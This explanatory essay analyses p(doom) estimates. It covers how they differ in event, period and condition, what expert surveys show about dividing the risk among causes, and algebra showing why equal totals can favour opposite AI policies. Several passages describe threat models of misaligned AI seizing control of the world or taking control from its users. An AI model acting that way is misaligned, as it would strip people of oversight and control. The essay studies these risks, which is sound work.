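# Why a single probability of AI catastrophe does not settle which policy to choose

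## What does a probability of AI catastrophe measure?

P(doom) is a person's single stated probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. The notation p(X) means "the probability of X", and "doom" stands for whatever disaster the speaker has in mind. The term began as a dark in-joke among rationalists, an online community that discusses reasoning and AI risk, and was probably first used in a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on the community's forum, LessWrong. It spread to newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and famous AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, started to warn about the technology.

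A probability of AI catastrophe combines the chances of all the ways the speaker thinks AI could cause one. People's estimates differ enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

A probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief. An insurer can count how many houses burned down last year, but nobody has a record of other civilisations that built machines smarter than themselves, so there is no frequency to use. Someone who says 20% means roughly that they would be as willing to bet on the catastrophe as on drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones, if they could collect on either bet. Two well-informed people can hold different degrees of belief without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

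A degree of belief can still guide a decision. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's 10% to 20% had no basis in science. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody boards a bus after hearing that it has a 10% chance of crashing. That seems right for the bus, where the passenger has only one decision to make. Hinton also calls such figures gut feeling, and how far to trust them is a separate problem. A more basic problem is that listeners often can't tell what the number is a probability of, even when the person giving it is sincere and careful.

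### Event, period and condition

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) argued that "p(doom)" covers several outcomes with very different probabilities, and that people who don't say which one they mean talk past each other.

Some people use "AI catastrophe" to mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. It calls a risk existential when recovery is impossible, because humanity is extinct or has permanently lost most of its prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential, while a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be existential even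 if it killed hardly anyone. An estimate therefore covers different futures depending on whether it counts deaths or permanent losses.

Some writers define the event precisely. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says at the outset that he means only extinction caused by AI. Since extinction would kill more than eight billion people, he can calculate that if mathematicians could lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication would have made no sense if he had meant "humanity loses control", because that doesn't specify how many people would die.

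The period covered matters as much. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future. The philosopher Toby Ord's widely copied estimates run to 2100, and readers who commented on King's essay thought that most current discussion concerns ten years or less. One of them noted that someone may believe that today's language models will never reach human-level intelligence, but that whatever eventually does will be hard to align with human aims. That person can consistently hold a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

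Last comes the condition, meaning what the speaker takes for granted. The largest assumption is whether anyone builds very advanced AI in the first place. Written out, the total is

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built) + P(not built) × P(catastrophe if not built).

If the second product is zero, two people can reach the same total for different reasons. One is certain that smarter-than-human AI is coming and thinks it has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. The other sees only a 25% chance that anyone builds it but an 80% chance of catastrophe if they do. Both arrive at 20%, though they disagree about how likely the technology is and how dangerous it would be. In practice, the second product is above zero because weaker systems could also cause disasters, for instance by helping someone make a weapon.

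A forecast is easier to interpret when its condition is explicit. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about AI for two decades, states that MIRI's scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if somebody develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. "This decade" refers to when the AI is built and leaves the date of the catastrophe open, so the statement is not a forecast of catastrophe by 2030, though it could easily be misread as one.

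The probability of catastrophe also depends on what people do about the risk. Another commenter on King's essay objected that p(doom) sounds like a constant of nature, when effective worldwide regulation might make it a lot lower. Suppose someone expects a 5% chance of catastrophe under strict international rules and 35% without them, and thinks there is a 50% chance the rules will be adopted. Their overall probability of catastrophe is then 20%. Anyone deciding whether to support the rules would want the two separate estimates, which can't be worked out from the 20% alone.

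### The public figures of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and said he personally thinks "it is >10% within the next decade" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

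Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate in October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50%, and said the figure was not precise. The other two estimates are second-hand. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Constantin reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%.

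| Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% | Fixed: AI kills all humans | Fixed: the next decade | Open |
| Irving, about 50% | Fixed: everyone dies | Open | Unclear: he names smarter-than-human AI as the cause, but may or may not be assuming that someone builds it |
| Amodei, 10% to 25% | Open: a "catastrophic outcome" | Open | Open |
| Hinton, 10% to 20% | Fixed: AI wipes out humanity | Loose: "the coming decades" | Open |

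Irving's essay gives a period of two to ten years, but that is when he thinks human actions will decide the outcome, and the deaths could come later. A figure he posted in mid-October, also 50%, is conditional on someone creating superintelligence, so the essay's figure is probably conditional too. Amodei's range is the hardest to use. In 2025 he spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and it is unclear whether a stable AI-run dictatorship or a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would qualify.

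None of the four statements includes the speaker's assumptions about safety work or regulation. Hubinger comes closest, since he adds that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. This helps explain why he is worried, but readers still can't tell whether his 10% already accounts for the chance that a plan is found in 2029.

Hinton's estimates show how much can change while the stated probability stays the same. MIRI's *The Problem* quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and also saying in April 2024 that he actually puts the existential threat above 50%. The higher figure is his own impression before he allows for colleagues who worry less, so one person can honestly report two numbers on the same subject. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report on his BBC interview that September,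 Hinton still thought 10% a reasonable guess but had cut the time he expects to ten years or less, having once thought in terms of 30 to 50. A 10% chance over ten years is about twice the risk per year of a 10% chance over 20.

Figures also lose their source and time frame when people repeat them. That report credits Hubinger's number to Coxon. Two weeks after the resignation, *The Irish Times* ran a column headlined *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), which seems to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. If the risk is the same each year, 10% over a decade means only about 4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 means more than 20% over the decade.

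### The causes inside the total

Even if a speaker has specified the event, the period and the condition, the total probability does not indicate how the catastrophe would happen. Four causes cover most of what people worry about.

*Misalignment* means that AI systems pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example Hinton gave in an interview, in which an AI is asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, but Hinton says a really smart one would realise that nobody meant this. He doesn't find that fully reassuring, because a system much smarter than its users may still take control from them as an efficient way to get things done. An *AI takeover* occurs when misaligned systems gain lasting control over the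 world. Humans might survive a takeover, so only some people include it in their probability of catastrophe.

*Misuse* means that people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. For example, a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible might use an AI model to design a pathogen, order the materials and fix the experiments that go wrong. The model works as its makers built it to. Grey and Segerie worry that one determined person with such help could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

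*Power concentration* means that a small group uses AI to gain or keep power that others can no longer check. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order or walk out. A president who replaces them with AI systems that obey only the president can cancel an election without risking a mutiny.

*Structural failure* means that competition, dependence on AI or weakened institutions cause the catastrophe, with no single system or person responsible. For example, companies might hand their decisions to AI because their rivals have, and governments might follow. After some years, nobody would remember how to run the food supply or the courts without AI, and people who disliked the direction society was taking could no longer change it.

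Grey and Segerie sort risks into only three groups and put power concentration under systemic risk, with mass unemployment and overdependence on AI. This grouping has some merit, because power can become concentrated without anyone planning it. But it seems better to count deliberate power grabs separately from competitive races. Unlike a race that no competitor wants to be in, a group trying to seize a state has members and a plan, and others can try to stop it.

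The borders are blurry however one draws them because, as Grey and Segerie note, most risks combine several factors. For example, a race between companies (structural) can push one of them to release a system it hasn't tested properly (misalignment), which then helps a terrorist build a weapon (misuse). If someone puts catastrophes involving misalignment at 15%, those involving misuse at 10%, and those involving both at 5%, the total is 15 + 10 − 5 = 20%, not 25%. To divide that total without counting any scenario twice, they have to assign each scenario to one main cause. A cause's *share* is the fraction of the total assigned to it. If misalignment gets half of a 20% total, its share is 50%, or 10 percentage points.

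### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Catastrophes differ in speed as well as in who or what causes them. A *sudden catastrophe* is a decisive event over hours to months, with little time to respond. In a *gradual catastrophe*, losses accumulate over years until nobody can reverse them. Each cause can lead to either kind, though it is easy to associate misalignment and misuse only with sudden catastrophes and the other two causes only with gradual ones.

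| Cause | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | AI systems disable power and communications and seize control within weeks | AI systems with slightly wrong aims run more of the economy each year, until people can't take it back |
| Misuse | A group releases an engineered pandemic | Repeated attacks on hospitals, grids and harvests wear a society down |
| Power concentration | A coup with AI-run police and weapons | A government slowly erodes courts, press and elections |
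| Structural failure | Automated systems that depend on one another fail together in a few days | Institutions decay as people come to depend on AI for work they once did themselves |

How quickly a catastrophe unfolds is a separate question from when it happens. A sudden one may be forty years away, and a gradual one could already be under way. A forecast's time period is hard to apply to the gradual catastrophes in the right-hand column, because "within the next decade" might refer to when the losses begin, when they become irreversible or when they are complete. Hubinger's figure avoids this ambiguity because it covers only futures in which all humans are dead by about 2036. It therefore leaves out most of the right-hand column, along with every outcome in which people live on under rulers, human or artificial, whom they can't remove. Someone who fears those outcomes most could accept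 his figure and still give a much higher total probability of catastrophe.

Suppose two people define their estimates more carefully than any of the public figures have. Both give a 20% probability of an existential catastrophe by 2050, and they make the same assumptions about whether anyone builds advanced AI and what governments do about it. One assigns 16 of the 20 percentage points to a sudden AI takeover. The other assigns 16 to a small group that slowly uses AI to become too powerful for anyone to challenge. Although their totals match, they may want different policies.

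## How do experts divide the total between causes?

The two people with matching totals of 20% are fictional. Real examples are hard to find because most people who publish a total don't publish a breakdown. The available evidence suggests that experts with similar totals can worry about quite different things. The most direct evidence is old, consisting of a 2020 survey and a list of probabilities that one researcher wrote in 2023. Later surveys reached more experts and included related questions, but didn't directly ask for each cause's share of the total.

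### One researcher's list

Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback. People often asked him how likely AI was to lead to a really bad outcome. In April 2023 he replied with a list of probabilities, because he thought the question had many versions with different answers. The largest was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. In the copy of the list in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, the 46% has three parts.

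| What goes wrong | Probability | Part of the 46% |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | Just under half |
| Most humans die for another reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | About a fifth |
| Humanity spoils its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% | About a third |

Christiano's takeover figure is the sum of two probabilities. He gave a 15% chance that humans build AI systems that take over, and a 7% chance that the systems humans build don't take over but build smarter AI, with a takeover some time later.

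Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, puts doom at 46%, and more than half of that comes from causes other than rogue machines. Someone who heard only the total would probably not guess this. The 9% is mostly war and misuse. The 15% seems to mix power concentration with structural failure, since a permanent dystopia could be a dictatorship or a society that nobody controls, and Christiano didn't separate the two. So even this list, which is far more detailed than most public estimates, can't be converted into a share for each of the four causes.

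The division also depends on which event is being estimated. In the same list, Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes. Takeover makes up 55% of that total, compared with 48% of the earlier one. The dystopias and unwise commitments are left out because they needn't kill anyone.

Christiano told readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for human-built systems was related to his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. He said he had thought about the other questions a bit in passing. With numbers this rough, we can't be certain that he considered takeover the largest item, but we can much more safely conclude that he didn't consider the others negligible.

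The division also includes a guess about what people will do. In the discussion below his post, Christiano estimated that the 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. Takeover therefore makes up less than half of the total partly because he expected people to work to prevent it. Another participant, many of whose numbers were close to Christiano's, was more sceptical of catastrophes that don't involve a takeover. He thought the world was very robust and would take active effort to derail.

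By November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, was more alarmed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". A week later, speaking as a private citizen in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He thought it would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. A second-hand report, EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), gives a figure near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

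All of these statements are about takeover. Christiano doesn't seem to have published new numbers for war, dystopia or the rest of the list, so nobody can work out whether takeover now makes up a larger share of his total or whether he has raised his estimates for every cause. The periods also differ, since the 46% covered the ten years after powerful AI arrives and the new figures start from today. The 2023 list still illustrates well what a total can contain, but it would be a mistake to quote it as his current view.

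### A survey that asked for shares

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, and 75 replied. The researchers were asked to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or some other one, had occurred. Because the question assumes the catastrophe, the answers show how researchers divide the total probability between scenarios, not how large they think it is. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could give identical answers.

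Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single superintelligent system quickly takes over the world. In another, many AI systems that have learned to seek influence gradually gain it. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, until people lose their say over the future. The other two were a war that wouldn't have become a catastrophe without AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

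The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Medians this similar can occur when the typical researcher has no idea which scenario is most likely and spreads the probability evenly, but they can also occur when researchers have strong and incompatible opinions.

Suppose six researchers each give 50% to a different one of the six options and 10% to each of the other five. Each option then gets five answers of 10% and one of 50%, so its median is 10%. All six medians are equal, although none of the researchers thinks the options are equally likely. The medians also add up to only 60%, because the 50% answers don't affect any of them.

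The actual answers looked more like strong disagreement than shared uncertainty. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and about half of the respondents gave 5% or less to at least two of the five scenarios. Clarke and his colleagues also calculated how far the answers for each option were from the mean, and the average distance ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the option. It would have been zero if everyone had agreed, and about 28 if the researchers had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option. The disagreement was therefore roughly a third to two thirds as large as it would have been in that even split.

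Adding up the medians can also mislead. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, but the median of respondents' own totals for the three scenarios is 50%. The median respondent therefore assigned half of the risk to misalignment, which is close to Christiano's 48%. The two figures aren't quite independent, because two of the three scenarios came from an essay by Christiano.

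The survey has several weaknesses, and its organisers said they would do many things differently if they ran it again. Respondents rated their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The form treated the scenarios as alternatives, although they overlapped. The definition of an AI catastrophe technically included disasters that better use of AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war that an aligned system could have stopped, and it is unclear how many respondents noticed. "Other" had the highest median, and most of the scenarios people described under it had no public write-up. None of the five scenarios was about a small group gaining lasting power. Respondents who feared this presumably put it under misuse or "other", so the survey gives no share for it.

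The survey is also more than six years old. The respondents hadn't seen ChatGPT, let alone AI systems that do days of programming work unaided. Even by then, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the scenario with the single superintelligent system since they first got involved in the field. They may have come to find it less plausible, or they may only have come to expect something else to go wrong first.

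More recent work supports the idea that experts disagree about the kind of danger as well as its size. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one that sees AI as a tool humans can control and another that expects agents they can't control. Field measured agreement with statements and didn't ask experts to divide the risk between causes, but two of the results hint at how some would divide it. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. These percentages add up to 114, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14% must have agreed with both statements. The catastrophe those people have in mind is probably not mainly an AI takeover.

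### Where experts want more work

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The contents of these totals are even less clear than usual. The question didn't mention AI, so some respondents may have included a nuclear war or a pandemic that had little to do with it. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not even make the future bad. Another wouldn't have counted a future in which humans deliberately hand over to a successor species that keeps many of their values.

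The organisers asked attendees whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each problem, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They did not ask attendees to divide their totals between causes. For AI-enabled human takeover, a form of power concentration that includes permanent authoritarian states, 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more, and the mean score was +0.78. The mean for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14.

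The question was about the current margin, meaning where the next person or dollar should go, and the answer depends on how many people already work on each problem. The result therefore doesn't show that leaders in the field now consider would-be dictators more dangerous than rogue AI. Suppose someone assigns 15 points of a 25% total to misaligned takeover and only 5 to power concentration. If a thousand people work on the first and thirty on the second, she can reasonably want the next recruit to work on the second. One attendee wrote that national security agencies were likely to handle AI-enabled bioterrorism, so the community should spend less on it. Another said outright that the answers reflected what seemed most neglected. We can't tell from either comment how likely the attendee thinks any of these catastrophes are.

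Some readers of the published results doubted that they represent the field. One objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed with a particular set of ideas, and had then recommended essays by prominent members of the same community arguing for more work on human takeover. If so, the survey mostly measured views that the organisers had selected for and encouraged. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which essays were prominent, that the disagreement about resources predated the meeting, and that many people had probably answered before reading the essays, though he admitted that he didn't have full data on this last point.

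The reply deals with the essays better than with the invitations. Another commenter listed groups with distinct views on AI risk, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause, and doubted that the strongest critics of the consensus from those groups had attended. An attendee thought that about half of the groups were decently represented. The −0.14 may also mean very little, because anyone who imagined a fixed budget had to mark something down to mark something else up, while those who imagined a growing budget could vote for everything.

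Attendees who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. This pattern is probably more informative than the averages. So opinions about where to spend the next dollar depend partly on how soon people expect the technology, which is a separate question from how they divide the risk between causes.

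### Separate probabilities for separate harms

Researchers can also ask for the probability of each harm separately. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does this with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly until 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. Rapid progress meant that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and slow progress meant that it is only a capable assistant.

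The forecast defines catastrophe much better than most public statements do. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or roughly 800 million people today. But like Hubinger's figure, the forecast leaves out dictatorships and AI takeovers that kill few people.

The panel also answered a separate question about political freedom. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are now democracies. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Experts who expected more of them to become authoritarian argued that AI strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

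The two figures show that a total based on deaths can leave out a danger that the same panel takes seriously. They don't show that power concentration is two and a half times as likely as mass death, because their dates are 60 years apart and part of the 25% presumably covers cases that would have happened without AI. Two countries falling under authoritarian rule also isn't an existential catastrophe, since voters or rebels might restore democracy a decade later. The medians can't show whether individual experts hold opposite views, with one giving 2% to one event and 50% to the other, and another giving the reverse.

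The only real share the panel produced was AI's share of the risk of any global catastrophe this century, which is a different total from the risk of an AI catastrophe. The median expert attributed about two thirds of that overall risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI dangers as substantial and separate. If experts can't agree on whether a future war counts as an AI catastrophe, they will also disagree about how much of the AI total to assign to war.

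The institute also asked the panel what would cause a smaller disaster, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. The most likely cause of an accident that kills 50 people may not be the most likely cause of human extinction, so this ranking is weak evidence about p(doom).

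Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to a breakdown by cause. They surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic results within five years, first if organisations carry on as they are and then if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. After each round, the experts saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own.

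| Risk | Current practices continue | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | About 17% | 7% |

Rescaling the first column to 100% would not give each risk's share of a total. Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks have a probability of at least 10% and the other six are above 5%, so they add up to more than 210%. The categories overlap heavily, so a single AI-assisted biological attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so a different group of 34 to 163 people rated each risk, and no individual divided up a total.

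The threshold for a catastrophe was also low. A loss of more than $100 billion or the collapse of democratic norms counted, as did more than a million deaths. This helps explain why the figures for 2030 are so much higher than the panel's 1% for the same year under rapid progress. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

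Even so, misuse and power centralisation score at least as high as misalignment, although the margins of error are too wide for the exact order to matter. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%. They disagreed particularly about the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, where there is little history to go by.

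### What is known about the shares

No recent large survey seems to have asked experts directly what share of the total risk they assign to each cause. The longest-running series of large surveys of AI researchers, which began in 2016, could provide these shares, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as coming soon. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

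In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models in November to estimate existential risk from AI and to choose its most likely main cause from a list of four. The median estimate of the total risk was 10%. Loss of control over AI was chosen as the main cause in 88% of the answers, competitive pressure in 10%, and malicious use in almost none.

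This is the only recent large data set with both a total and a cause, but it can't replace a survey of people. Kauk points out that the models' answers aren't independent judgments and probably reflect what humans have written, including published expert polls. The 88% also measures how often a cause was named as the main one, not its share of the risk. If every model divided the risk 40–30–20–10, with loss of control at 40%, then 100% of them would name loss of control. Surveys of humans that ask only for the main cause would have the same problem.

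That leaves Christiano's list and the 2020 survey as the best evidence on shares. Both put misalignment at about half, but both come from people who work on AI safety, and neither is recent. Individual answers in the survey were often far from the middle. Nobody has a usable figure for power concentration, the topic on which attendees of the 2026 summit most wanted more work. An expert who gives a total of 20% today might assign most of it or very little of it to misalignment, and the published surveys offer no good way to guess which.

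## How can the same total support opposite policies?

How experts divide their total among kinds of AI risk matters because many proposals seem likely to lower some of these risks and raise others. For example, a government might merge its country's AI companies into one supervised project. The engineers would no longer have to race a domestic rival, so they could take longer over testing. But whoever controlled the project would have technology that nobody else in the country could match. Whether the merger is a good idea depends on how much of the danger comes from hasty engineering and how much from people who would abuse that control. The division would not matter for a policy that cut misalignment, misuse, power concentration and structural failure by a quarter each, because that policy would bring any total of 20% down to 15%.

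Some algebra makes this exact. Call the total R, and call the shares of the four causes s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, which add up to 1. A *policy multiplier* is the factor by which a policy changes one part of the risk, so 0.5 halves it, 2 doubles it and 1 leaves it alone. If a policy has the multipliers m₁ to m₄, the remaining risk is

R × (s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + s₃m₃ + s₄m₄).

The bracket is an average of the multipliers, with the shares as weights. If it comes to 0.8, the policy removes a fifth of the risk. A policy with multipliers m leaves less risk than a policy with multipliers n if

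R × (s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + s₃m₃ + s₄m₄) < R × (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + s₃n₃ + s₄n₄).

R appears on both sides, so it cancels. If the only question is which policy leaves the lower risk of catastrophe, the answer depends on the shares and the multipliers, and someone who knows only R can't work it out.

### Two analysts who both say 20%

This example uses invented numbers. Analysts A and B both give a carefully defined total of 20% for the probability of AI catastrophe, but A worries mostly about misalignment and B about power concentration. They must choose between the supervised national project and wide dispersal, in which the government makes sure that many companies, universities and countries have AI of similar strength, partly by encouraging open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

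| Cause | A's points | B's points | Multiplier, national project | Multiplier, wide dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 14 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Misuse | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Power concentration | 1 | 12 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Structural failure | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | | |

The multipliers are based on the assumption that a single project tests its systems more carefully and keeps dangerous models away from terrorists, but doubles the chance that somebody uses AI to take lasting power. Dispersal makes a power grab much harder because the plotters' opponents have AI too, but it also lets more terrorists and careless developers get capable systems.

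For A, the project leaves a risk of 14 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12.8%. The same calculation gives the other three results.

| | National project | Wide dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.8% | 23.9% |
| B | 29.3% | 15.1% |

A should support the project and B should oppose it, even though they agree about the size of the danger and about everything the two policies would do. B estimates that the project is much worse than doing nothing, and A thinks the same of dispersal.

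Both analysts would rank the policies the same way if they were far less worried. If all their points are divided by ten, so that each total is 2%, the project leaves A at 1.28% and B at 2.93%, while dispersal leaves A at 2.39% and B at 1.51%. In a debate about the national project, A's natural ally is therefore someone who thinks the danger is a tenth as large but divides it in the same way. Sorting people by their totals would group A with B instead.

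The total does affect how much is at stake. For A, the project beats dispersal by 11.1 percentage points when the total is 20%, but by only 1.1 points when it is 2%. The smaller advantage could change the decision once the comparison includes the money the project would require or the freedom it would restrict.

### The break-even split

Somewhere between A and B is a person who has no reason to prefer either policy. The division of the total at which two policies leave the same risk is their *break-even split*. To find it, keep misuse at 3 points and structural failure at 2, as both analysts do. If misalignment gets x points, power concentration gets the other 15 − x. The remaining risks are

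project: 0.5x + 1.8 + 2(15 − x) + 2 = 33.8 − 1.5x

dispersal: 1.2x + 4.5 + 0.4(15 − x) + 2.2 = 12.7 + 0.8x.

These are equal when 2.3x = 21.1, so x is about 9.2. Anyone who gives misalignment more than about 9.2 of the 20 points should prefer the project, and anyone who gives it less should prefer dispersal.

Knowing which cause someone considers most likely doesn't settle which policy their estimates favor. For a person who gives 9 points to misalignment and 6 to power concentration, misalignment is clearly the biggest worry, and the project halves it. Yet the project leaves a risk of 20.3%, while dispersal leaves 19.9%. Compared with dispersal, the project has an advantage of 0.7 for each point of misalignment and a disadvantage of 1.6 for each point of power concentration, so a point of power concentration counts more than twice as much in this choice. A survey that asks experts only for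 the main cause would wrongly suggest that this person's estimates favor the project.

Those two figures also show that neither policy does much good near the break-even split. This result depends on the multipliers used here, and other pairs of policies could both help, or both do harm, at the point where they tie. In this example, someone near the break-even split should probably look for a third option. A policy that cut all four risks by a fifth would reduce the total to 16%. It might be a decent compromise for A and B. By A's estimates, the total risk would be 3.2 percentage points higher than under the project, and by B's it would be 0.9 points higher than under dispersal, but each would avoid the policy they think makes things worse.

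These results depend on multipliers that nobody can measure. The break-even point would fall from 9.2 to about 6.1 if the project multiplied power concentration by 1.2 instead of 2, and rise to about 10.9 if the project tripled it. A, at 14, and B, at 3, would still disagree in both cases. A would prefer dispersal only if the project multiplied power concentration by more than 13.

A's preference is much easier to reverse by changing the multiplier for misalignment. Suppose A decides that a secretive project with no outside critics would make misaligned AI more likely, and changes that multiplier from 0.5 to 1.3. The project then leaves a 24.0% risk of catastrophe, slightly worse than dispersal. So two people who divide the risk identically can also want opposite policies. Their argument about a national project may be over whether one project would be more careful than five, and not over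 how the risk is divided.

For the same reason, knowing each risk's share of the total is not enough to choose a policy. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposed that the world should spend resources on risks in proportion to their contribution to the total if they are equally tractable, meaning that a given effort would reduce each by the same amount, or if nobody knows which is more tractable. *A critique of The Precipice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Ord made hardly any effort to estimate tractability. The objection has some force even for ordinary spending decisions. The difficulty is greater for A and B, because Ord's rule is about how to divide effort among risks, while the policies they are considering lower one risk by raising another.

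An official with no view of her own might think that A and B are equally likely to be right. Averaging their estimates, she attributes 8.5 percentage points of risk to misalignment and 6.5 to power concentration. The total risk would then be 19.5% under dispersal and about 21% under the project, so she should choose dispersal, though the margin is small. If she could find out before choosing which analyst was right about how the risk is divided, she would pick the project in A's case and dispersal in B's. Her expected risk would fall by more than five percentage points, to about 14%. A guarantee that the total is exactly 20% would not reduce her expected risk, since both analysts already agree on that.

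### Where the total comes back in

R cancels only if the multipliers stay the same whatever the total is, which is a reasonable approximation for small totals but not for large ones. With B's shares, the project multiplies the whole risk by 1.465. Applied to a total of 80%, that would give a risk of 117%, which is impossible, so multipliers above 1 have to shrink as the total approaches 100%.

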